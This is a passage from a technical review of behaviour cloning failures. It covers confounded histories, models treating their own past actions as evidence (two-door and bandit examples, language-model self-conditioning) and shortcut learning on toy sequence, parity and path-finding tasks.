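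They accept that a hidden common cause would harm the policy even with unlimited data. The waiting car is an example, because the actual colour of the light determines both the expert's previous action and the next one, while the policy receives only a faulty reading of that colour. The two groups therefore disagree less about partly hidden states than about tasks in which the policy observes the full state.

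A policy with error rate $\epsilon$ on the expert's recordings would make about $T\epsilon$ mistakes in a rollout of $T$ steps if mistakes did not affect later steps. But a mistake can lead to a situation from which the policy never recovers, so that every remaining step is also wrong. Such a mistake can happen at any of the $T$ steps and make up to $T$ steps wrong, so the expected number of mistakes is on the order of $T^2\epsilon$ in the worst case. With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1 per cent, $T\epsilon$ is 0.1 and $T^2\epsilon$ is 10.

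Whether a policy comes near the worst case depends on the task. In the easy regime, as Spencer and colleagues call it, the policy can represent the expert exactly, and the error goes to zero with enough demonstrations and a large enough network. In the hard regime, the policy cannot represent the expert and reaches states that the expert never visits. The demonstrations don't show how to recover from those states, so someone has to ask the expert. The standard method, DAgger, collects the expert's answers for states the policy has reached. De Haan and colleagues needed tens of thousands of these answers for Hopper.

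Between these lies the "Goldilocks" regime, in which the policy still cannot represent the expert exactly, but the expert visits every state that the policy will reach, even if only rarely. The policy's extra cost compared with the expert is then at most

$$\min(T C u \epsilon,\; T^2 \epsilon).$$

Here $C$ is the largest ratio of how often the policy visits a state to how often the expert did, and $u$ is the largest loss in performance that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over afterwards. Spencer and colleagues propose reducing this loss without further help from the expert. They run the policy in a simulator, measure which states it visits too often, and give the expert's actions in those states more weight in training.

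In the waiting car, the expert spends one frame per wait in the state "light green, was braking". A policy that stays stuck for 100 frames is in that state 100 times as often. Giving the green frames 100 times the weight raises their 0.0097 to 0.97 and leaves the 0.0297 for red frames unchanged, so the model's estimate of the chance of going rises from 25 to 97 per cent. The weights have to depend on the actual light, which a simulator can supply, because weights that depended only on the reading and the previous action would multiply both numbers equally and leave the estimate at 25 per cent. The new policy would also set off whenever it misread a red light, which would change the states it visits, so the algorithm repeats the procedure with each new policy.

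Spencer and colleagues did not show a practical gain from reweighting, because plain behaviour cloning already came close to the expert on most of their test tasks. They attribute this to stronger optimisation and different networks from those in earlier work. When they added the previous action to the input, the average reward in MountainCar rose slightly, from −107.8 to −105.4, whereas de Haan and colleagues had found harm. In the walking tasks, the average reward fell from 5,349 to 4,451 for Walker2d and from 3,353 to 2,919 for Ant, but rewards varied so much between runs that neither fall is firm evidence of harm. The MountainCar result suggests that better training can remove the harm from a redundant input. But the policy sees the full state in all these tasks, so the results are not evidence of what happens when part of the state is hidden.

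### Unfamiliar histories

The demonstrations may also contain too few different histories, as Mark and colleagues argue. If a task has ten stages and people can complete each in three ways, there are 59,049 possible histories, and 1,000 demonstrations cover less than 2 per cent of them. After any other history, the policy has to extrapolate, even if the current scene is familiar.

Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, raise a related possibility. A policy with a longer history has more inputs that can look unfamiliar. Suppose a robot arm wobbles and then returns to a normal position. A policy that receives only the current state immediately has a familiar input again, but a policy with a history continues to receive the wobble until it drops out of the history window. Adding more demonstrations would not change this if the expert never wobbles.

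The explanations can all be partly true, but they lead to different predictions about the effect of unlimited expert recordings, and to different fixes.

| Explanation | Prediction with unlimited recordings | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance on a non-causal feature | The fault can persist, because the feature still predicts the expert's actions | Use interventions to find the true causes and remove the other inputs |
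| Distribution shift amplified by feedback | The fault disappears if the policy can represent the expert and the recordings cover every state, but can persist otherwise | Ask the expert about states the policy reaches, or reweight the demonstrations with a simulator |
| Too few distinct histories | The fault shrinks as the recordings cover more histories | Collect more varied demonstrations, or reduce the history to fewer distinct cases |
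| Larger input space | The fault persists, because the policy's own mistakes still produce unfamiliar histories | Shorten the history, or add demonstrations of recovery from the policy's mistakes |

### What happens with unlimited data

Park and Levine tested the effect of unlimited data. They wrote scripts that move a simulated robot arm to resemble human demonstrations, with varied speeds, smooth curved paths, and occasional mistakes followed by recoveries. They generated 25,000 new episodes for every 100,000 training steps and discarded the old ones, so the policies could not memorise a fixed dataset.

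Policies that received the current state and the 24 states before it, about half a second of movement, had lower prediction error on both measures than policies that received only the current state. Yet adding the history could also lower the success rate, even in a basic task. Overfitting cannot explain this, and a shortage of demonstrations is unlikely to, at least for histories that the scripts themselves can produce.

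The lower prediction error probably comes from regularities in the scripted movements, similar to the habits of human demonstrators. The fastest movements are about twice as fast as the slowest, and the script plans each path in advance, so half a second of history helps predict the next action even if the task doesn't require that speed or path.

This result means that lowering $\epsilon$ may not reduce mistakes in rollouts. It is consistent with the bounds of Spencer and colleagues, which only limit how bad a policy can be. A policy with a smaller error on the recordings can do worse if its remaining errors occur where they do more damage, or if it chooses worse actions in states outside the recordings.

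Park and Levine leave open whether success fell because the policies copied the previous action or because the input space was larger. Another of their experiments suggests a way to distinguish these explanations. They multiplied the position coordinates in the input by 0.1 or by 10, which changes their scale but not the information they contain. The resulting policies had almost identical prediction errors but very different success rates. Park and Levine then ran the policies in one of the tasks, used the script to find a correct action in each state that a policy reached, and measured how far the policy's action was from it. This error tracked success better than the error on the recordings. If someone made the same measurement for policies with history, copying should shift the actions towards the previous action, whereas unfamiliar inputs should cause errors with no such preferred direction.

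### Does scale remove the problem?

Some researchers expect the problem to fade as models and datasets grow. Yue, Salia and colleagues provide the main evidence in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning* (2026). They trained models to play three-dimensional video games from the screen image and the player's previous keyboard and mouse actions.

They began with a small braking task. The input says whether there is an obstacle and whether the brake light is on from the previous step, and contains three random numbers as distractions. The expert brakes exactly when there is an obstacle. Since obstacles last for several steps, the brake light also predicts braking well. The researchers scored each network by comparing two unusual situations:

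$$c = \log p(\text{brake} \mid \text{obstacle, light off}) - \log p(\text{brake} \mid \text{no obstacle, light on}).$$

The correct rule gives an infinite score. All the networks with a nonlinear layer came close to this rule, and deeper ones did so faster. A purely linear network made no progress, even though a linear rule solves the task. But the input in this task always shows the obstacle correctly, which corresponds to $m = 0$ in the waiting car example, so the previous action adds nothing once the network has learned to use the obstacle. The experiment shows that depth can speed up this learning, but it doesn't show that depth helps when the observation is ambiguous.

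For the video games, the researchers trained models with 150 million to 1.2 billion parameters on up to about 7,000 hours of human play. They then replaced some images in a sequence with images from other scenes of the same game, kept the recorded actions the same, and measured how much the model's predicted probabilities changed. A large change means the model relies on the images. This "causality score" generally rose with model size and the amount of data, except with the smallest dataset, of 30 million frames.

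The score shows that a model reacts to the images, but not that it reacts to the right things in them. A model that changed its action because the wallpaper was different would also score well. Models that make more confident predictions can score higher without using the images any better, and the score kept rising while models were overfitting. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that reliance on images and generalisation do not always go together. The score therefore supports a weaker conclusion than the claim on their project page that scale is "a practical, robust solution" to the causal problems of game-playing agents.

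Copying in their models also depended on more than scale. It was pronounced when they had little data and when the main network predicted the keyboard and mouse actions directly. It became much weaker with more data and with a small additional network that turns the main network's output into actions. They kept the previous actions as input because models with this input held a key down or paused as people do, whereas models without it tended to act continuously.

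Park and Levine showed that more data of the same kind is not always enough. However, they studied narrow tasks, while Yue and colleagues used more than 40 games. Greater variety might weaken accidental correlations that quantity alone leaves intact. Nobody has yet made a direct comparison by measuring task success with and without history as both variety and model size grow.

The condition $m < p$ suggests that scale should help when the light is visible. A larger network with more training data may misread the light less often, and once its error rate falls below 1 per cent, the waiting car leaves. If a lorry hides the light, more recordings only give a more precise estimate of the 1 per cent chance that the light has just changed. A different kind of recording can help when the light is visible but hard to read. In less than 1 per cent of the dataset of Yue and colleagues, a person took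 over from a policy that had got stuck or was behaving badly. For the waiting car, just over two such takeovers at a green light for every 100 recorded frames of waiting would make going the most likely action after a green reading.

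## When a model treats its own past actions as evidence

When an expert has information that a model doesn't receive, the expert's actions reveal some of it. In the waiting car example, the driver saw the true colour of the light, so the driver's braking was good evidence that it was red. The driver had chosen every past action in the recordings, so the policy learned to treat past braking as a sign of a red light, even when the braking was its own. But the policy's braking was based on faulty readings, so it gave no evidence about the light beyond those readings.

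### Two doors

Suppose either door A or door B is right, with equal probability. An expert with imperfect information picks the right door 90 per cent of the time. After each pick, a signal reports success or failure, and it is correct 80 per cent of the time. A model learns from recordings that show the picks and signals but not which door was right.

The model then has to act without any information, so it picks A at random, and the signal indicates failure. There are two ways to calculate the probability that A is right.

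| | A is right | B is right | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting the pick as evidence | 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.09 | 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.04 | 0.09 / 0.13 = 69% |
| Counting only the signal | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | 0.10 / 0.50 = 20% |

The first calculation is correct for the recordings. When the expert picked A and the signal reported failure, A was right 69 per cent of the time, because the expert is more reliable than the signal. The second is correct for the model's own pick, because the model picks A equally often whichever door is right. A model trained on the recordings uses the first calculation in both cases. After its own pick of A and a failure signal, it therefore puts the chance that the expert would pick A next at 65 per cent instead of 26 per cent, so it probably picks A again.

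Further failures make this worse. Each pick of A multiplies the odds in favour of A by nine, and each failure divides them by only four. If the model picks A again and fails again, its probability for A rises to 84 per cent, and after a third failure to 92 per cent.

More recordings would not help, because 69 per cent is the right answer for the recordings. Removing past picks from the input would not help either, because the model could not tell which door a failure signal refers to. The model has to use the pick to interpret the signal without counting the pick as evidence.

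### Conditioning and intervening

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, give the formal account of this error. Let $\theta$ be the hidden fact, $a$ the action and $o$ the observation that follows. Conditioning on the action means updating on it by Bayes' rule, as if the expert had chosen it:

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\, P(a \mid \theta)\, P(o \mid \theta, a).$$

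Intervening means that someone without access to $\theta$ sets the action, which the notation marks as $do(a)$:

$$P(\theta \mid do(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\, P(o \mid \theta, a).$$

The only difference is the factor $P(a \mid \theta)$, the expert's probability of taking the action given the hidden fact. In the two-door example, it is 0.9 if A is right and 0.1 if B is right. A model that acts without knowing $\theta$ should leave this factor out. Ortega and colleagues call the errors that result from keeping it "self-delusion".

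The paper illustrates the difference between conditioning and intervening with a five-armed gambling machine. The best arm pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The expert picks the best arm 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. The paper shows three runs of 20 rounds for each formula. With conditioning, two of the three runs settled on a wrong arm, and one of these picked the same wrong arm in 19 rounds although only five rounds paid out. With intervening, all three runs ended up picking the best arm most of the time.

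The right formula depends on what causes what. If picking a door determined where the prize was, the pick would be real evidence of its location. Both formulas would give the same predictions if the model received $\theta$ as input, and their predictions differ only slightly if the observations almost reveal $\theta$.

Ortega and colleagues propose teaching a model the second formula by letting it act during training. The model predicts the expert's action and samples its own action from that prediction. Only the model's action enters the history. An expert who knows $\theta$ then reveals what they would have done, and training raises the probability that the model gives to that answer. In the two-door example, the model at first picks A in half of the episodes, whichever door is right. When A fails, it is still the right door in 20 per cent of cases, so the expert answers "A" 26 per cent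 of the time, and the model learns to give A that probability. Ortega and colleagues prove that the method produces the intervening formula if the model is flexible enough.

This resembles DAgger, which also queries the expert about situations the model has reached. But DAgger was designed to handle unfamiliar situations, and its advantage shrinks as the model gets better at predicting the expert, whereas the bias from a hidden fact remains even if the model predicts the expert perfectly.

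Recordings alone are not enough for this training. If the model picks B where the expert picked A, the recording doesn't show what signal B would have produced. Another recording that starts with B may not supply the missing signal, because it may come from an episode in which a different door was right. Ortega and colleagues leave open how to learn from recordings alone, but they think it will require assumptions about the hidden fact.

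Access to the environment can partly replace the expert. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, trained a small transformer on a game in which a player tries to open a lock by setting 15 switches to a secret code. Ten digits of the code never change, and the other five vary between games. The recorded experts knew the whole code, so the model learned to expect that the lock would open after its own guesses too. The researchers then let the model play, labelled its failures and trained it on the results. This made its predictions more accurate. The mismatch between the predicted and true chances of the lock opening, measured as a KL divergence, fell from 1.39 to 0.18. But the model's success rate at finding the code barely changed, rising from 16.3 to 17.1 per cent.

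### When the history can reveal the hidden fact

A model that starts with less information than the expert may be able to catch up. In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) study tasks where a hidden context, such as which door is correct, stays fixed for a whole episode. They assume that the observations eventually reveal the context and that the model can recover from the mistakes it makes before then.

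Under these conditions, they prove that training on the model's own trajectories can match the expert's average performance over a very long episode. The average gap to the expert is at most $\epsilon H$, where $\epsilon$ is the model's eventual error on its own histories and $H$ is an upper limit on the performance lost in recovering from one mistake. Early errors drop out of the average. The bound for training on the expert's trajectories alone adds up the errors from the whole episode. Swamy and colleagues prove that early errors do this much damage in some tasks, even if the error on the expert's histories later falls to zero.

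They also ran the five-arm task for 2,000 steps, varying the noise in the expert's choices and in the feedback. The intervening formula matched the expert whenever the feedback contained any information. The conditioning formula matched the expert in some settings, but in others it repeated its first random choice indefinitely and was right only a fifth of the time. A slight change in the noise could switch it between these outcomes.

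The two-door example shows where such a boundary comes from. Let the expert be right with probability $q$ and the signal with probability $r$, both above one half. Suppose that a model using the conditioning formula has become almost certain of the wrong door. If it samples its picks, it picks that door with probability $q$, just as an expert would if that door were right. The average change per round in the log odds of the wrong door is then

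$$(2q-1)\ln\frac{q}{1-q} \;-\; (2r-1)\ln\frac{r}{1-r}.$$

The first term comes from the model's own picks and the second from the signals. The change is positive exactly when $q > r$. If the expert is right 90 per cent of the time and the signal 80 per cent, the model can therefore stay with the wrong door forever. If the expert were right only 75 per cent of the time, the model would eventually leave it. Swamy and colleagues likewise found that conditioning worked in a wider range of settings when the expert made more mistakes.

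The learners in the five-arm task applied the two formulas exactly, so their results follow from the formulas and don't show what neural networks learn. The neural network experiments used two simulated robots that had to run at a target speed. The expert knew the target. One robot's policy received only a signal that it was too fast or too slow, and the other's received the target at step 200. Adding the last five timesteps to the input made behaviour cloning worse on both robots. DAgger showed no such sharp decline, and it eventually predicted the expert's actions better with the history than without it. This fits the theory, but DAgger also trains the policy on unfamiliar histories that its own actions produce, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of treating the policy's past actions as evidence.

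### Errors in a language model's history

A language model also receives its own earlier output as input. Douglas and colleagues give the example of a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". In human writing, a stated name is usually evidence that the writer knew it, so the model may make the same error as in the two-door example and continue as though Maxwell were the author.

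In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) measured a related effect with a simple addition task. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each word a number between −99 and 99. Each turn, the model receives one word and has to add its number to a running total. An answer counts as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong.

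Accuracy per turn still fell as the conversation went on. To find out whether the length of the history or the mistakes in it were responsible, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect after a history without errors, so length alone did not explain their drop in accuracy. Their accuracy fell steadily as the share of errors rose, an effect the researchers call "self-conditioning".

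Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer to the earlier answers, which may explain why. Sinha and colleagues also reviewed annotated failures of language-model agents and estimated that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 20 per cent of failures on GAIA (questions that require tools), 33 per cent on WebShop (online shopping) and 48 per cent on ALFWorld (household tasks in text). These estimates depend on judgement, and an agent may repeat a mistake for other reasons.

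Reasoning doesn't always protect a model. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave 11 reasoning models wrong solutions to problems and told them to check those solutions before writing their own. Accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20 per cent, and it still fell substantially when the prompt labelled the solution as wrong. On ten problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, one wrong solution lowered GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 51.9 to 17.5 per cent, but GPT-5's only from 88.8 to 88.1 per cent. These results may differ from the Qwen3 result because the models had to check the wrong solution and so couldn't leave it out of their reasoning.

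### Inference or copying?

Unlike the two doors, the running total involves no hidden fact about the task, because the dictionary, the previous total and the new word are all in the prompt. The closest thing to a hidden fact is the reliability of whoever wrote the answers. A page of sums with several mistakes probably contains more, so a good predictor of human text should predict more. If a model treats its own answers the same way, its mistakes become evidence of a careless writer. Sinha and colleagues similarly suggest that the model drifts towards a "personality that makes errors". Their experiment doesn't distinguish this from a simpler explanation, that the model imitates patterns in its input without inferring anything about the writer.

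*Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) provides the best evidence for copying. Gumaan gave six small language models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, a record of a failed tool call and its error message. The average probability of the failed call, among four possible calls, rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it. By replacing the error message with a neutral acknowledgement, Gumaan found that the presence of the call accounted for 83 per cent of the effect.

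In the two-door example, the pick outweighs the failure signal, but the signal still lowers the probability of A. In the simulated office tasks, the error message slightly *raised* the probability of the failed call, perhaps because it repeated some of the same words. The correct call, which shares most of its text with the failed one, also became more likely. Replacing the failed call with a short description of what went wrong removed 76 per cent of the effect, although the description still showed that the model had tried that tool. These results suggest that the models were copying text. The effect was weaker in the larger model of each family, and Gumaan warns against extrapolating to much larger models.

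In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) asked 22 open models pairs of yes/no questions on the same subject, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is physically demanding, and fixed the first answer. The direction and size of the shift in the second answer varied with the pair of questions, and Armstrong could partly predict them from how similarly the model represented its answers to the two questions. Copying doesn't explain this, because it would always push the second answer towards the same word as the first.

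This looks more like inference, but it isn't clearly a mistake. The main prompt asked the model to answer as a randomly selected adult in a survey. A person's first answer is evidence about their other opinions, and the model's first answer helps determine which person it is portraying. The model's own action is then real evidence, as it is when a pick determines where the prize is.

The two-door explanation also assumes that a model treats its own actions and other people's alike. Chat models mark who wrote each message, so they could learn to treat them differently. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), a model tended to stick with an earlier answer when it could see that the answer was its own, but not when the prompt attributed the answer to another model. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that models often fail to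 correct errors in their own output that they correct when someone else presents them, and suggests that their training data contain too few examples of writers correcting themselves. These models distinguish their own text from other people's, but they give their own more weight. The intervening formula requires them to give other people's actions more weight, since another person may have known something the model didn't.

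In ordinary conversations, a model's own earlier replies seem to do little harm on average. Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, replayed 2,973 conversations with five models, replacing each of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged". The final score rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. This average combines the benefit of removing misleading replies with the harm of removing useful ones. Among 237 conversations chosen because the model had done worse than when given a single complete prompt, replacing just one reply improved the result in 63.7 per cent, although most of the replacements tried made no difference.

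A history of errors can also help. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents that had recovered from one error recovered from 56.8 per cent of later errors and 76.0 per cent of later errors of the same type. This difference may also arise because some types of error are easier to recover from. But a record of a mistake and its correction contains information about what works, just as the failure signal contains information about the doors.

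## Reproduce the fault on small tasks with a known rule

People can disagree about how much a model's earlier survey answers or tool calls should influence its next one. A small artificial task avoids this disagreement because its rule determines the right answer after any history, including histories that never occur in the training data. Researchers have closely studied three such tasks: continuing a number sequence, telling whether a count is odd or even, and finding a path through a graph.

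### A number sequence with two formulas

In the number sequence of Chen and colleagues, each term is the sum of the previous three modulo a prime $p$, meaning the remainder after division by $p$. To derive the two-term formula that serves as a shortcut, write the rule for two successive terms:

$$\begin{aligned} q_t &= q_{t-1} + q_{t-2} + q_{t-3} \\ q_{t-1} &= q_{t-2} + q_{t-3} + q_{t-4} \end{aligned}$$

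Subtracting the second line from the first cancels $q_{t-2}$ and $q_{t-3}$ and leaves $q_t - q_{t-1} = q_{t-1} - q_{t-4}$, so

$$q_t = 2q_{t-1} - q_{t-4}.$$

If each term is the sum of the previous three modulo 7, a sequence that starts 1, 2, 4 continues with 0, because 1 + 2 + 4 = 7. The next two terms are 6 and 3.

| Terms so far | True rule | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4 | 0 | none (too few terms) |
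| 1, 2, 4, 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 1, 2, 4, 0, 6 | 3 | 3 |
| **3**, 2, 4, 0 | 6 | 4 |

In the last row, the first number is 3 instead of 1, but the last three terms are unchanged, so the right answer is still 6. The shortcut gives 2 × 0 − 3 = −3, which is 4 modulo 7. This is a simple history swap test, and it works only because the altered sequence breaks the rule.

The difference also matters in a rollout. The shortcut is the same as

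$$(q_{t-1} + q_{t-2} + q_{t-3}) + (q_{t-1} - q_{t-2} - q_{t-3} - q_{t-4}).$$

The first bracket is the true rule. The second is the error in the previous term, which is always zero in the training data. A model that uses the shortcut therefore repeats its own errors. Suppose it writes 5 instead of 3 as the sixth term, 2 too high. The last three terms are now 0, 6 and 5, so the rule gives 4, but the shortcut gives 6, which is again 2 too high. Every later term is also 2 higher than the rule requires. A model that had learned the true rule would make one mistake and then continue correctly from the new state.

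### The delay decides which formula a model learns

Chen and colleagues define a shortcut's delay as the number of predictions it misses at the start. This shortcut misses only the fourth term, so its delay is 1. Other rules have shortcuts with longer delays. For example, sequences that follow $q_t = 2q_{t-1} + 6q_{t-2} + 9q_{t-3}$ modulo 127 also obey $q_t = 16q_{t-2} + 81q_{t-6}$, which needs six earlier terms instead of three and so has a delay of 3.

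The researchers trained small transformers on 300,000 sequences for each of several rules and measured accuracy at each position. With delays of 1 and 3, the models readily learned the shortcut but struggled to learn the original rule, so they did badly on the early predictions. With delays of 5 and 7, they learned the shortcut first and the original rule later. With delays of 9 and 13, they tended to learn the original rule directly. The boundaries are not sharp, since one model with a delay of 9 used the original rule for the early predictions and the shortcut for later ones.

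A likely reason is that a longer delay leaves more predictions that require the original rule. A model that knows only the shortcut gets all of these wrong, so learning the rule reduces the training loss more. In driving data, change points have the same role.

To test this, Chen and colleagues gave the first prediction 40 times its normal weight in the training loss, much as some robotics researchers give more weight to change points. The models then learned the original rule without first relying on the shortcut. But they took longer to become accurate at later positions, where the shortcut would have been easier to learn.

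Accuracy on normal sequences cannot show which formula a model uses at these later positions. Chen and colleagues therefore tested the models on sequences of independent random numbers, where different formulas give different answers. They used the models' attention patterns to choose which earlier terms to consider, then looked for the formula that best reproduced the outputs. The attention patterns alone would have been misleading. In a related experiment with rules that use only two terms, the models also attended to older terms, but randomizing those terms barely affected their accuracy.

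Average accuracy can also hide the shortcut. In another experiment, each sequence followed one of two rules, and the model had to work out which one. If at least one rule had a shortcut with a delay of 1, models reached about 95 per cent accuracy overall but failed on the first prediction. If both rules had only shortcuts with longer delays, none of the models generalized to new sequences. Models also stayed near chance when the rule could change at every step, which prevents any single-rule shortcut from working reliably. So removing a shortcut doesn't guarantee that a model will learn the intended rule, because the shortcut may have been the only part of the task it could learn.

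### Counting ones instead of tracking odd and even

*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) uses "shortcut" in a different sense. An automaton is a machine with a limited number of states, and each input either changes its state or leaves it alone. The parity automaton has two states, which record whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. A one flips the state and a zero leaves it alone.

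The obvious way to find the final state is to apply the inputs one after another, which takes 100 steps for 100 inputs. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, often far fewer than 100. Liu and colleagues call a solution a shortcut if the number of layers it needs grows more slowly than the length of the input. One general method combines neighbouring inputs in pairs, then combines the pairs, and so on, which takes seven rounds for 100 inputs. Liu and colleagues prove that transformers can represent a shortcut for every finite automaton.

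Parity has an even shorter solution. A single attention layer can add up all the ones at once, and the rest of the layer can then determine whether the total is odd or even. If the network does both steps correctly, its answer is right for every input.

Liu and colleagues ran experiments with 19 automata and sequences of 100 inputs. For every automaton, the best of 20 training runs exceeded 99 per cent accuracy on new sequences of the same kind. In the parity task, half of the training inputs were ones on average. Accuracy fell when this proportion changed, varied with the number of ones in the sequence, and dropped sharply on longer sequences. An LSTM, a recurrent network that updates an internal memory after each input, remained perfectly accurate in all these tests.

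Liu and colleagues suggest that the transformer had learned whether a total is odd or even only for totals it had seen. Only about one in 3.5 million sequences of 100 fair coin tosses contains 75 or more heads, and the models trained on at most a million sequences, so they saw almost no examples of those totals. A network that has learned each total separately can't use the fact that 73 is odd and 74 is even to work out that 75 is odd.

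The total determines the state for every possible input, so it is not a surrogate like $q_{t-4}$. The model fails only when converting unfamiliar totals to the state. A history swap test shows the difference. If a history containing 40 ones is replaced with one containing 50, the model should give the same correct answer, but a history with 80 ones may change its answer even though the state is the same. More varied training data should help here by covering more totals, whereas more sequences that obey the three-term rule, however varied, would not expose the shortcut $2q_{t-1} - q_{t-4}$ at later positions.

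Liu and colleagues describe their shortcuts as valid computations that can become shortcuts in the usual sense when a model has learned them only partly. They fixed the problem by training the transformer to write down the state after every input and to favour recent tokens. The transformer then needed only the last written state and the next input, and it was perfectly accurate on longer sequences and on sequences with other proportions of ones.

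### Later work on state tracking

Counting itself may not be the difficult part. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) compares three kinds of task on strings made from two letters. It reports that transformers generalized well to longer strings on counting and majority tasks, with accuracy above 96 per cent on majority, but not on parity. This fits Liu and colleagues' explanation, since a majority task only requires comparing totals, while the answer to a parity task changes with each additional occurrence of the counted letter.

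Transformers can also learn a separate solution for each sequence length. In *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) trained networks to add numbers modulo $m$, a task that becomes parity when $m$ is 2. Training a transformer on one length did little to help it with other lengths and sometimes made it worse at them, whereas recurrent networks used what they learned from one length on the others. A transformer can therefore do well on a test set of mixed lengths without having learned one general procedure.

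The format of the answers greatly affected how much data transformers needed. For sums modulo 5 with up to 20 numbers, a transformer needed about 1,700 examples if it read all the numbers before writing out the running totals, but about 2 million if it had to give each total as soon as it read the corresponding number. The first format lets the model look back at the totals it has already written, while the second requires it to work out each total from the inputs again. If the training data contained only the final sum, transformers learned only the smallest versions of the task.

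Adding recurrence to a transformer helps on some tasks. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) tests models on tracking the order of five objects. After 256 swaps, its recurrent model gave the right final order 97.3 per cent of the time. A standard transformer was right 0.85 per cent of the time, no better than guessing among the 120 possible orders. But on the standard version of the task, where the inputs are not limited to swaps, no model exceeded 1.5 per cent at this length. On parity, models with perfect accuracy at the training length differed in how well they handled longer inputs.

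A good result on one small task is weak evidence about another, even when the two look similar. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) compares strings built from the blocks "ab" and "bbaa" with strings built from "ab" and "aabb". Transformers trained on strings of up to 50 letters generalized to longer strings very differently on the two tasks.

### Finding a path when the data give away the first step

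In the task of Bachmann and Nagarajan, several arms lead outward from a central node. The model receives a shuffled list of the connections, the centre and a goal at the end of one arm. It has to write the path from the centre to the goal. Suppose node 7 is the centre, the goal is 8, and the connections are

2→8, 7→3, 9→1, 7→5, 3→9, 5→2.

The right path is 7, 5, 2, 8. The only choice is between 3 and 5 at the first step, and the easiest way to make it is to work backwards from 8 to 2 to 5. *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (2026) points out that predicting this one node requires a search along the whole arm.

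During training, however, the model receives the correct earlier nodes. Given 7 and 5, it can predict 2 by finding the connection that starts with 5, without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's cues. To test for the cheat, they gave trained models a random neighbour of the centre as the first node. On graphs with up to ten arms, the models then followed that arm to its end at least 95 per cent of the time, whether or not it led to the goal.

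This task also differs from the number sequence because the previous node is part of the state. On the correct arm, following that node's only outgoing connection gives the right next node. But the training data includes the correct first node, which already determines the arm, so the model can predict all the later nodes without learning to choose the arm.

The table gives the accuracy of GPT-2 Large, a language model from 2019, after training on 200,000 graphs. The number of nodes per arm includes the centre. The test graphs had the same shape as the training graphs but new labels and connections.

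| Training method | 2 arms, 5 nodes | 2 arms, 20 nodes | 5 arms, 5 nodes | 10 arms, 5 nodes | 20 arms, 5 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of arm | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| Standard training | 48.9% | 49.2% | 19.4% | 10.3% | 3.5% |
| Predict only the first node | 50.2% | 50.4% | 18.9% | 10.4% | 4.5% |
| Hide the earlier nodes | 99.9% | 0.0% | 99.0% | 97.8% | 0.0% |
| Write the path backwards | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.6% | 99.8% | 99.9% |

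Standard training was no better than picking an arm at random. The model succeeded when it had to write the path backwards, because each node has only one predecessor. The remaining method replaces the earlier nodes with identical dummy tokens, so the model has to predict the whole path from the graph. This method solved three of the five graph types. In the successful runs, the model learned the nodes near the goal first, which suggests that it was working backwards. Among smaller networks trained this way, a transformer solved only the easiest graph type, and Mamba, a recurrent model, solved none.

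### Does the cheat cause the failure?

Training on the first node alone removes the cheat, but the model still fails. In *On the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models*, Frydenlund (2024) found the same with smaller networks and concluded that the cheat is irrelevant to the underlying difficulty. All 11 runs failed for each number of arms from two to five.

Bachmann and Nagarajan interpret the result differently. They think the first node is hard to learn by itself and that the later nodes could have helped the model learn it. The cheat makes those nodes so easy to predict that they no longer help. They argue that a model gets no partial credit in a search with several steps, since one wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. If a model had ten possible operations for each of four steps, it would have to find the one correct combination out of 10,000.

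These views are compatible if the cheat wastes useful training signal but doesn't otherwise interfere with learning. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) supports this reading. It reports several changes that make the task learnable: hiding or replacing some of the earlier nodes, training the model to rank all the nodes still to come, training on arms of different lengths, and choosing the goal from anywhere along the arm. The last two leave the cheat available, so the model can learn the task even when the cheat isn't prevented. Frydenlund argues that all these changes work by giving the model smaller versions of the problem to learn from.

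All of these methods stopped working as the graphs grew. Choosing the goal from anywhere on the arm worked well when the model received new graphs throughout training, but succeeded in only three of 20 runs under conditions closer to the original experiment. Some changes can also introduce a new shortcut. In the 2024 paper, all runs succeeded when the start and goal came before the graph and each arm's connections stayed in order. Frydenlund later pointed out that with this ordering, the first node is always the same distance before the goal in the list, so a model can find it by position.

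Frydenlund also questions whether choosing an arm is the hard part. In one experiment, the models had to list the first and last node of every arm before writing the path. They could identify the first nodes and the last nodes, but usually failed to match each first node to its last node, even though this only requires following the arm from one end to the other. Only 4 of 80 runs learned the task.

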